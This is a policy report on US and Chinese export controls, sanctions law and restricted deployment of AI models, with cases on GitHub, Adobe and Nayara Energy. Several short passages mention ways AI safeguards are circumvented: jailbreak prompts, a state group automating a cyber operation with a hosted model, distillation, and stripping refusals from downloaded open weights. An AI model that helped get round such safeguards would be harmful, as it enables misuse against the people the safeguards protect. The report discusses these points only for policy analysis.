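# Export Controls on AI Model Access and Safety-Motivated Restricted Deployment

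## Export controls, remote access to models and restricted release

Export controls are laws that limit which goods, software and technical knowledge people may send abroad or share with foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US export controls on products with both civilian and military uses. Export controls have usually applied to physical goods or files, such as machine tools or technical drawings.

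An AI developer that fears misuse of a new model may release it only to selected users or with some of its abilities blocked. This is called restricted deployment, and it developed as a voluntary practice, separate from trade law.

Export controls and safety-motivated restrictions on AI models have overlapped several times, most abruptly on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to suspend access by any foreign national to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer, including Americans. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to do this to ensure compliance. An order about foreign nationals led to a shutdown for everyone because of how each kind of restriction works and whom it excludes.

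### Why developers hold models back

A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model with custom software around it to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, includes this example in its history of how developers came to ration access.

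Restricted release goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI limited access to GPT-2, a text generator that is very weak by present standards. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, expected that such technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda within a year or two. OpenAI therefore shared the model with selected partners and published versions of it in phases, which it called staged release, so that people could study each version before the next came out. A staged release also produces evidence that laboratory tests cannot, since, as RUSI notes, developers themselves concede that many pre-release evaluations are harmless stand-ins for the real task.

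Developers can also block particular abilities by training the model to refuse certain requests or by filtering out dangerous answers before they reach the user. Users sometimes find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past these safeguards. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can yet build a useful model that is impossible to jailbreak, and that the realistic aim is to make misuse harder with several layers of defence, including monitoring and vetting users.

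Vetting also lets a developer give some people more access than the public gets. A security tester, for example, may need the model to write a working attack, which a public version should refuse. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing both admit selected defenders on special terms. An organization with this kind of access is called a trusted partner. The developer may vary the access according to the partner's expertise and control the environment in which the partner works.

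All of this depends on the developer keeping the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. While the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers use the model over a network, the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts and repair safeguards quickly. Even then, a rival can copy some of the model's abilities by sending it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the replies, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek and others of doing this.

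Each company that restricts deployment sets its own access tiers. RUSI asks who defines these tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. It reports that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have. RUSI also argues that giving the US government early access can help a developer win public contracts and hold off rivals, and that being named a trusted partner may carry commercial value. Restricting one developer's model does not limit access to other companies' open-weight models, some of which now come close to the best closed models on tests of cyber skill.

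### How a US export control works

An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR." Items are commodities, software and technology, where technology is roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the EAR cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin wherever it is, apart from listed exclusions. They also cover foreign-made products with more than a set share of controlled US content (generally 25 percent of the value, or 10 percent for a few embargoed countries), and some products made with specified US technology. An item can be covered even if it has no military use, as the purpose clause that CustomsMobile reprints mentions purely civilian items.

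Published information and software fall outside the EAR, as do the results of fundamental research (work whose findings scientists ordinarily publish) and items that another agency controls exclusively, such as weapons under the State Department's rules. BIS has the power to require a license for anything that is subject to the EAR, but not every such item needs one.

The next question is whether an export has occurred, and the law defines "export" more broadly than everyday usage does. If an engineer in Seattle emails controlled technical data to a colleague in Berlin, that is an export to Germany. If the colleague forwards the data to Warsaw, that is a reexport, which US law still governs. If the colleague passes the data to another firm in Berlin, that is an in-country transfer. If the engineer shows the data to an Indian citizen at the next desk in Seattle, the law treats this as an export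 to India, called a deemed export, even though the data has not left the building.

Deemed exports have limits that matter for AI. They cover technology and source code (the human-readable form of a program), but not object code (the form a computer runs). They also require a "release", which BIS defines as an inspection that reveals the technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of it. Giving someone a password also counts if the giver knows it will lead to an unauthorized release. U.S. citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, are not foreign persons, so a green card would exempt the Indian colleague. BIS's *Deemed Exports* confirms this exemption and adds that many deemed-export licenses concern people doing scientific research. For everyone else, a release is treated as an export to their most recent country of citizenship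 or permanent residence.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), whether an export needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it and what else they do. List-based controls concern the first two. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List on which each entry has a classification number, and that number and the destination together determine whether a license is necessary. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are designated EAR99, and most of them can go to most places without a license.

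End-use and end-user controls can apply even to an EAR99 item. According to BIS, they cover work on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, and military or military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. They also cover organizations that BIS has named on its Entity List because their activities run against US security or foreign policy. Many of these controls depend on what the exporter knows. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller who sees strong signs of a missile program cannot claim ignorance because nobody told him about it.

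Export restrictions can also depend on who owns an organization. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule to extend the restrictions on certain listed organizations to their affiliates, known in the trade press as the 50% Affiliates Rule after its ownership threshold. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones the rule's return to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the delay to the trade truce between the United States and China. The reach of an export control can therefore change for reasons unrelated to the controlled item.

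An exporter who needs permission can apply for a license or look for a license exception, which is a standing permission to export without one. The Code of Federal Regulations lists exceptions for temporary exports, replacement parts, gift parcels and encryption products, among others. Each exception has conditions, and an exporter who uses one without meeting them, even by mistake, has exported without a required license.

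BIS can also bypass its public lists by sending one company an is-informed letter, telling it that a specified transaction now needs a license. The letter takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking, and shipments already on their way have to stop. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Those letters named particular customers and often foreshadowed public rules. The June 2026 order used the same kind of letter but applied to every foreign national, a breadth Just Security describes as unprecedented.

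Companies take a doubtful letter seriously because of the penalties. According to BIS's *Penalties*, a criminal violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a company from any transaction subject to the EAR, and it can impose a temporary bar, for up to 180 days at a time, without hearing the company first. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlawful exports to China, the second-highest penalty in the agency's history. Even so, a BIS official has complained that the maximum fines are too low, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

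The provider of a hosted model has more to fear from the fixed penalty per violation than from the penalty of twice the transaction's value, which is the greater concern for a seller of heavy machinery. Each answer may cost only a few cents to produce, but a popular service produces a great many. If BIS counted each answer to a foreign user as a separate violation, the total possible penalty would soon exceed the company's value.

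### Sanctions are a different body of law

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions, while a different department runs export controls. Export controls restrict items based on where they are going and who will use them. Sanctions forbid dealings with a particular country, government, company or person, even when the dealing involves no controlled item, or no item at all.

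Sanctions cover services more broadly than export controls do. The main statute behind them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, covers transactions and property in which a foreign national has an interest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that OFAC's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services. A company that runs software for a blocked customer may therefore break sanctions law even if BIS does not consider the service an export.

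In other respects Treasury's powers are narrower. To protect the free flow of ideas, Congress has barred the use of that statute against "informational materials", and litigants have tried to claim this protection for AI models. According to the Harvard Law Review, OFAC also has no direct counterpart to the is-informed letter. To exempt a class of transactions from sanctions, OFAC issues a general license, which is roughly equivalent to a license exception under export controls. The two regimes partly overlap, and permission from one department does not replace permission from the other.

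### Weights, computing power and answers

When someone abroad uses American AI, what crosses the border depends on how they use it. They may obtain a model's weights, rent computing power to run a different model, or send a question to a model on an American server and receive an answer.

Export law applies most easily to model weights, because transferring the file gives the recipient the technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology, so the deemed-export rule would apply to a foreign employee who handles them inside the United States. BIS created a classification for the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, said in May that it would not enforce the rule that included it, and formally removed the classification in November 2026. Once a developer publishes its weights, no one can practically contain them.

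For many years, BIS took a relaxed view of access to computing power. In reply to a company's question, BIS (2009) said that selling time on a network of computers is not exporting, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. The service is therefore not subject to the EAR, and the provider need not ask about customers' nationality. However, software that the provider sends to the customer can still be an export, the provider may not knowingly help certain weapons programs, and serving some customers may require a Treasury license.

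Under that view, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced US chips could still rent them in a data center in a third country. BIS moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to bring remote access to computing further into line with the controls on physical shipment. Anyone exporting or transferring the chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capability that BIS adds up across linked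 data centers. Centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

Answers from a hosted model resemble rented computing in some ways and a software product in others. The nearest precedent is BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned applications that customers used on a server without downloading them. BIS reasoned that no software is exported when a foreign user sends data to a US server and receives processed data in return, even if the user is a foreign government and the software is a restricted encryption product. It added that there may be an export of technology in such cases. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, summarizes the traditional position that remote use was not an export as long as the user could not download the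 software and received no code, license key or controlled technology. The firm reads the November 2026 rule as narrowing this exception but not abolishing it. Lawyers dispute whether Commerce could treat the use of Fable 5 as an export despite these opinions.

Model weights, rented computing power and hosted models also differ in what a government or developer can take back. Nobody can recall weights once a foreign user has copied them. A cloud provider can stop renting out computing power, but the customer keeps whatever it has already trained. A hosted model can be shut off for everyone within hours, and users keep only the answers they have already received. Safety-minded developers prefer hosting for this reason, but it also makes a hosted model easy for a government to shut off.

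### Two ways of sorting users

A developer running a restricted release wants to know what people intend to do with the model, whether they are competent to do it, and how well they will protect their access. Export controls are mostly based on nationality, location and ownership. A foreign military hacking unit would fail both tests, but the results of the two are often largely unrelated.

A careful vetting program would probably admit a Brazilian engineer who works in Chicago on a temporary visa and patches software for a hospital chain, because she has a defensive purpose, the right training and an employer with good security. A control on all foreign nationals would exclude her. A deemed-export rule would not cover a US citizen in the same city who writes ransomware, because he is not a foreign person. Vetting can also fail. A program that looks only at skill and stated purpose could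 admit someone whose employer belongs to a hostile state.

End-use controls restrict exports according to their purpose, but the purposes they name are mostly states' weapons and military programs. They leave out much of what worries AI developers, including fraud and ordinary cybercrime. The EAR also contain something close to a vetting program. A foreign company that may lawfully hold US technology can, on certain conditions, share it with an employee from a third country after screening the employee for substantive contacts with arms-embargoed countries. The company must keep a security plan and records of the screening, and the employee signs a non-disclosure agreement. BIS states in that provision that nationality does not, in and of itself, prohibit access. This kind of individual screening suits an employer with a personnel file better than a website with millions of accounts.

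A model provider can see how a customer uses the model and perhaps where the customer connects from, but it does not ordinarily know the customer's citizenship or immigration status. Under the 2009 opinion, cloud companies did not have to ask. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. A company that cannot tell permitted users from forbidden ones, and faces a penalty for each mistake, has good reason to cut off both. This is overcompliance, in which a company shuts out more people than the law requires because separating the two groups is costly or risky.

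### Service, partners and research

Losing access to a model first damages continuity of service. A hospital or bank that uses a hosted model in its daily work has no copy to fall back on. A developer that finds a safety problem can often limit its response to one ability or a few accounts, and can give notice. An is-informed letter leaves little room for either, and Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Customers can also lose the use of ordinary software, though more slowly. When BIS imposes a license requirement on software after the first sale, every later license key, including those for renewals, needs a BIS license too, so a customer may keep the program but lose the ability to run it.

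Partner programs are vulnerable to deemed-export rules because developers approve organizations, while the rules apply to individuals. Admitting a company therefore does not settle whether its foreign employees may use the model. Reddie records that when Commerce eased its order two weeks later, it had to name the approved organizations and then add their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A partner list that a developer drew up for safety reasons can thus become a government-approved list that gives its members commercial advantages.

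Effects on research access are harder to observe, because studies that could not be carried out leave no record. Evaluators, the government bodies and outside groups that test models for dangerous abilities, are often foreign or employ foreigners. The exclusion for fundamental research gives them limited protection, because it exempts the results that scientists publish but does not clearly exempt the unpublished model they study. Their legal exposure is also likely to grow. RUSI found that as models become more sophisticated, evaluators will need more access to help developers find jailbreaks and other flaws. Evaluators who only send questions to a hosted model can cite the 2014 opinion, but those who need to inspect the weights or source code are requesting what the deemed-export rule most plainly covers.

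## Controls on model weights in the United States and China

The weights of even a very large model fit on a portable drive. At one byte per parameter (a single learned number), a model with two trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes. Anyone who copies the weights can avoid the developer's vetting and monitoring, so a government control on weights could in principle reinforce a restricted release. The United States adopted such a control in January 2025 and never enforced it. China proposed one in October 2026 and has required exporters to register certain transfers since the day of the proposal.

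### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added model weights to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (elementary calculations such as multiplications).

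A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what a leading AI chip of the time managed in practice, would need about 8,000 years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer with 32,000 such chips could reach it in three months. The threshold was practical because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. But it measures only computation, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less. Distillation can also give a small model some of a larger model's skill while keeping its training far below the threshold.

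The control did not cover published weights, in keeping with the general exclusion for published technology. BIS also meant to exempt closed models weaker than the best open model, since restricting them would deny an adversary very little. Each release of a stronger open model would therefore have narrowed the range of closed models the rule controlled.

The rule required a license to export weights in this category to any country, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. Under a license exception, companies based in any of 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could receive weights there without a license. The exception also depended on where the recipient's ultimate parent was headquartered, so the London subsidiary of a Chinese company would not have qualified. The rule also covered some weights that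 companies trained abroad on controlled American chips, which closed an obvious loophole.

BIS attached security conditions to storing weights in less trusted countries. The conditions were meant to let an American or allied company run its model from a data center outside the group of 18 if the site was secure enough against physical and network break-ins. Companies had until January 2026 to meet some of the requirements, but BIS abandoned the rule about eight months earlier.

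The new category controlled the transfer of copies of model weights abroad, and in that respect it was far narrower than the order that Anthropic received in June 2026. It did not apply to customers abroad who sent questions to a model on the provider's servers, because they received answers and no weights. It also did not govern how developers stored weights inside the United States.

### Rescission without a test

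In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The weights category stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS formally removed them in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule otherwise about chips and rented computing power. BIS confirmed there that it had never enforced the regulations.

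Nobody therefore knows from experience whether 4E091 would have stopped a dangerous transfer, delayed a research partnership or improved how anyone stored model weights, so arguments about its effects are based on its text.

US law now has no separate category for model weights, so a lab that wants to send them abroad is subject to the general export rules. Unpublished weights are probably still technology subject to the EAR, the end-use and end-user controls still apply, and BIS can impose a license requirement by letter. The June 2026 letters described by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) applied only to Anthropic's models. A standing category, whatever its faults, would have let every developer know in advance which weights were controlled.

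### China's Announcement No. 48

By the summer of 2026, Chinese officials were also discussing export limits. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, cites a July 7 Reuters report that officials had met with domestic AI companies to consider restrictions or licensing for advanced models, possibly including open ones. They also considered making the theft or leak of proprietary model technology an offense under the 2015 National Security Law. RANE adds that GLM 5.2, a model from China's Z.ai, was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities.

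That month China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly called for open source and sharing, and in the same speech asked for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, judged that the government had not yet decided how to balance these aims, although some observers took Xi's call for openness as settling the matter.

On October 16, in Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the national catalogue of export-controlled technology, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The catalogue has one list of technologies that are banned from export and a much longer list of restricted ones, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. When the commerce ministry revised the catalogue earlier, it explained that restricted technologies need an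 export license, while unlisted ones may be exported freely once the exporter registers the contract (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*).

The public could comment until November 15. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026, so the thresholds could still change. *No Getting Away Now: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong Zhihui, 2026), an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang, sets out the main thresholds for models and for agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

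| Technology | Proposed treatment | What brings it under control |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited | The data used |
| Models trained on "important data" | Restricted | The data used |
| Core technology of frontier models | Restricted | Any one of: training compute of at least 10²⁶ operations; at least 2 trillion parameters; abilities among the world's top ten |
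| Agents that plan their own work | Restricted | Chains of at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the task and 90% success on subtasks |
| Groups of cooperating agents | Restricted | At least 60 agents at once, taking no more than twice a single agent's time, with 85% consistency |
| Agents that use outside tools | Restricted | At least 200 third-party tools, with 90% accuracy in choosing them and 90% success in combining three or more |
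| High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work | Prohibited | The intended use, together with the performance thresholds for agents |

Chinese data security law treats "core data" as more sensitive than "important data." These two entries apply to models of any size.

The draft's compute threshold for frontier models matches BIS's, but its parameter count can cover models that the compute threshold does not. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. A model that used all of its two trillion parameters on every token would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 8 trillion tokens. But many large models use only a small share of their parameters on each token, and a model of the same size that used 50 billion would need about 330 trillion tokens. Such a model could stay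 far below the compute threshold and still fall under the draft because of its size.

By contrast, the top-ten test depends on other companies, so a competitor's actions could cause a developer's model to become restricted or stop being restricted. The top ten also often differs between leaderboards.

Rong applies the size and ability tests to current models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it among the world's top ten, so it would meet the ability test but not the size test. Whether the weights are already public matters more in practice. DeepSeek has published the full weights of V4-Pro under a permissive license, so they fall outside the control, as do the open versions of the Kimi and Qwen models. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so this exclusion does not apply to it.

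Two further entries in the draft cover cyber abilities. One would prohibit the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and the other would restrict AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The ministry's spokesperson said that the malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure and that non-state actors might acquire it. American developers give much the same reason for restricting their own cyber models, so this is perhaps where the draft comes closest to safety-motivated restricted deployment. Most of its other thresholds depend on how advanced or strategically valuable a technology is.

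### Registration and the open developers

The registration duty took effect on October 16, before the catalogue was final. Since then, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register first on the ministry's online platform, even if the export was already under way. The duty applies when an exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad or licenses it for use there, and when the technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign entity. The ministry may also require registration in other cases by notice, a power that resembles the is-informed letter. The exporter reports the parties' identities, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value.

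The provision on changes of control follows Meta's deal to buy Manus, a company that developed its AI agent in China. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. In April 2026, Chinese authorities ordered the parties to undo the deal, and by August Manus had declared itself independent again. Rong treats the case as an important reason for the new controls, which would give officials advance notice of a similar sale.

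The draft excludes technology already in the public domain, including model weights that developers have already published. Publishing a new restricted model would count as an export but would qualify for an automatic license, which the spokesperson said would let the exporter proceed more or less as soon as it files. Automatic licenses would also cover computing centers that Chinese companies build and run for themselves abroad, and joint research that uses foreign resources.

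How automatic this is in practice remains unclear. The one reported test comes from Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "China AI Ban" About?* (2026), a post by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. It named DeepSeek and MiniMax as two leading companies that had completed registration since the announcement. An English news report, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), translated this as saying they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds like official approval. The Chinese wording is closer to saying that they completed the formalities and then went ahead with their open releases and overseas licensing, which would make registration a notification rather than an approval. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment, and the outlet that first ran the English report had not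 verified the post.

Columnist Catherine Thorbecke takes the middle view in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing is not shutting off the flow of open models but is making clear that it can. The draft supports her view because it still requires a license, and a ministry that grants licenses automatically on filing could later decide to review applications first.

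### Placing a copy with a foreign evaluator or host

Suppose an American lab wants an outside group to test its newest closed model, and the group needs its own copy of the weights. The AI Diffusion Rule's license exception would have allowed a private testing company headquartered in London to receive them. An equally competent Brazilian company would have needed a license because of where it was headquartered, and BIS would have been inclined to refuse. A better security record or a more urgent test would have helped the Brazilian company only if BIS chose to make an exception.

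A lab looking for a foreign cloud host would have faced similar questions, plus the storage conditions. An American cloud company's well-guarded data center in a country outside the 18 might have qualified, but a local company would have had a much harder time qualifying with one built to the same standard.

Today the lab could probably send the weights to either testing company without a license if no end-use control applied and BIS had not sent the lab a letter about that model. This is easier for the lab, but it also means no general export rule requires the recipient to store the copy securely. The lab would have to write security requirements into its contract.

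Suppose a Chinese lab wants the same kind of test for a closed model with more than two trillion parameters. The spokesperson's criterion is whether restricted technology moves out of China, and installing a restricted model locally abroad meets it. Once the rules take effect, the lab could get an automatic license if it put a copy on an overseas cloud that it owned. It would presumably need an ordinary license to give the copy to a foreign evaluator or a foreign-owned host. The spokesperson did not list safety testing among the cases for automatic licensing, though the lab might try to present the work as joint research. Until the rules take effect, the lab would probably have to register the transfer as a license to use Chinese technology abroad.

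Either lab could avoid the controls on weights by keeping its model on its own servers and letting the evaluator send it questions. The spokesperson said that under the Chinese draft, access through an API (the interface by which one program calls another), an app or a web page is not an export of the model's technology, even when the model itself is restricted. Such access is enough for tests that need only prompts and answers.

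Either lab could instead publish the weights, and any evaluator could then download them. The American lab would have been outside 4E091, and the Chinese lab would have an automatic license. Both governments thus made it easier to publish a model than to share it privately with one careful institution. Their reasons include respect for open science and, in China's case, a wish to keep foreign developers building on Chinese models. For managing dangerous abilities, however, the private transfer should be the easier one, because the lab can limit it by contract and require the recipient to delete the weights afterwards.

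### Theft, storage and published weights

Controls on model weights improve safety most while few copies exist. Each additional copy is another place from which someone can steal the model, and a developer under commercial pressure may accept a cheap host with weak security. If secure storage is a condition of export, the host must invest in protection to get the business. The condition also gives a safety-minded lab a reason it can cite when a customer wants the weights on easier terms.

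Export controls do less to prevent theft. Hackers ignore licensing requirements, and export law only adds another charge to those they already face. The most valuable weights also tend to be stored on the developer's own servers in its home country, where storage conditions for exports do not apply. In July, Chinese officials discussed an offense for stealing or leaking model technology. This would address theft more directly, although criminal penalties deter employees better than they deter foreign intelligence services.

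These benefits end once a developer publishes a model's weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that the developer then loses control over the model, and that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. The first claim is hard to dispute, because people who have downloaded a model can train its refusals away and pass the result on, and the original license can't physically stop them.

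The second half depends on where a usable chokepoint remains. Computing power is one candidate, and the November 2026 rule on chips and data centers is meant to control it. But only about ten to twenty-five advanced AI chips are needed to hold a two-terabyte model in memory. Chip controls can make it expensive to serve such a model to millions of people or to train its successor, but a small criminal group could still rent enough chips to run one copy.

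The other point at which a government could control weights is just before publication. China's draft requires a filing then, even if officials now intend to approve filings with little scrutiny. BIS gave up this option when it excluded published weights from its controls, and a US license requirement for publication would meet First Amendment objections. Neither government can impose such a requirement on the other country's developers. If a Chinese company publishes a model as capable as a closed American one, US controls on the American weights no longer prevent anyone from obtaining that capability.

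Safety is also an argument for open publication. Yuyuan Tantian contends that training a frontier model takes enormous resources but testing one for safety takes far fewer, so open weights allow many more people to check a developer's claims. The point about testing is correct, and open weights would help the Brazilian evaluator a great deal. But the evaluator could not get the model withdrawn if the results were bad. Even if the developer published a corrected version, the flawed one would stay in circulation.

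A government that closed the chokepoint late would face the same difficulty. Thorbecke worries about the start-ups and research institutions around the world that depend on Chinese open models. If Beijing stopped granting automatic licenses, these users would keep every version they had already downloaded, including its flaws, but lose access to new ones.

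## How sanctions law has cut off cloud services

Sanctions cut people off from hosted services, and sometimes from the files they had stored there, years before anyone could lose access to a hosted AI model. Most of the people affected were using ordinary software for routine work, and their providers had not objected to how they used it.

### GitHub in Iran, Syria and Crimea

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, hosts code in repositories that owners can keep private or make public. It began restricting users in sanctioned regions on July 25, 2019, according to IASGE's *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community*. GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) attributes the restrictions to existing US sanctions, which generally forbid American companies from doing business with anyone in certain countries.

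GitHub users in Iran, Syria and Crimea lost their private repositories and paid accounts but could still use public repositories. Techdirt's *What Happens When The US Government Tries To Take On The Open* (2019) includes the case of one of them, Anatoliy Kashkin, a 21-year-old Russian citizen living in Crimea. GitHub applied the restrictions based on where people lived or connected from, not their citizenship.

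GitHub gave users no warning because, according to its chief executive, Nat Friedman, it understood the law to prohibit advance notice. GitHub's guidance on trade controls interprets the law as also generally barring restricted users from downloading or deleting the contents of a private repository. Those with free individual accounts can make the repository public, but cannot make it private again. A programmer with an unreleased product therefore had to choose between making the code public and losing the use of it.

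GitHub also restricted some people by mistake. GamesIndustry.biz's *US trade sanctions force GitHub to restrict access* reports that users could lose access merely by traveling to a sanctioned region, and that they had to leave and appeal to get it back. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that GitHub had closed the account of a computer science professor at a Canadian university. Friedman said that wrongly flagged users could get the restrictions lifted within hours by filling out a form.

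Iranian users waited about seventeen months to regain full access to GitHub. On January 5, 2021, GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced a US license to offer all its services in Iran, public and private, free and paid. In a statement that MSPoweruser reproduces, Friedman said that GitHub had spent two years showing OFAC how developers' use of the site served American policy on free speech. The license did not cover Crimea. Syrian users regained private and paid features only after the United States eased its sanctions and export controls on Syria in 2025. GitHub also promised them Copilot, its AI coding assistant, at that time.

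The effect of the restrictions on people's work is harder to establish. *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,743 users whose profiles placed them in Iran. It found that 34 percent stopped contributing during the restrictions and that about 96 percent of those came back after the license. The 96 percent figure means little, because the sample excluded everyone who made no contributions in 2022 and so would have missed most people who left for good. The 34 percent figure is more informative, though some of those users would have paused anyway. The study also describes 3,748 users who kept contributing as having found a way around the sanctions, but many of them may have used the public repositories that GitHub had left open.

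### Adobe in Venezuela

Adobe sells design software such as Photoshop by subscription and stores customers' files online. On August 5, 2019, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13884* (2019), published in the Federal Register, which blocked the Venezuelan government's property and barred Americans from providing it with funds, goods or services. The order defined the government broadly, including the central bank, the state oil company, anything they owned or controlled, and anyone acting on their behalf. It did not cover the general population. In *Trump Administration Imposes Broad Sanctions on the Government of Venezuela*, the law firm Akin Gump noted that the order was not a comprehensive embargo, contrary to early press reports.

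Two months later, Adobe announced that it would deactivate every account in Venezuela. In a notice that Tsai (2019) quotes in *Adobe to Ban Users From Venezuela*, the company gave people until October 28 to download their files and said that the order ruled out refunds. On October 9, Adobe told PetaPixel (2019) that it would now refund customers who had bought directly from it and would keep Behance, its site for displaying creative work, open to Venezuelans. The order had not changed in between, which suggests that the first notice went further than the law required.

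Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order (update)* (2019) raised the same doubt about the ban as a whole. OFAC (2023) later said that Americans may deal with the country and its people as long as no blocked person is involved and no other sanctions order forbids the conduct. Adobe may have been unable to tell whether a blocked person was involved. If a wedding photographer and a designer at the state oil company both subscribed with personal email addresses, their accounts would look much the same.

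By the end of October, Adobe had obtained a license to keep selling its creative and document software in Venezuela. It promised to restore any lost access within a week and added 90 free days to subscriptions. Most subscribers therefore lost little or no service after spending three weeks preparing for a full cutoff.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

On July 18, 2025, the European Union included Nayara Energy in a new round of sanctions on Russia, and within ten days Microsoft had suspended its services to the company. Nayara runs India's third-biggest refinery and about 6,600 filling stations, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of it. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025), employees could not reach their official email or the company data they needed for daily operations. Nayara turned to an Indian provider,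 Rediff.com, so that its staff could communicate. Outlook Business reports that the company had no advance warning or time to plan a transition.

The sanctions had already caused Nayara a commercial problem before it lost Microsoft's services. It was running its refinery at a reduced rate because it lacked storage for its fuel and shipowners wanted to end their contracts.

Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports Nayara's complaint that Microsoft was withholding data and products for which it had fully paid. S&P Global quotes Nayara's claim that the suspension rested on Microsoft's own interpretation of the EU rules. The court issued notice on July 28, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, just before the hearing. According to WorldECR (2025), the court left Nayara free to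 return if the problem recurred. Microsoft said it was still discussing continuity of service with the European Union. No court had by then decided whether the sanctions had required the suspension.

Nayara's description of the damage changed after the dispute ended. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) quotes the company as saying that there was "no disruption to business continuity," which is hard to reconcile with its petition. The company had reason to emphasize the harm when seeking an urgent court order and to play it down when reassuring customers.

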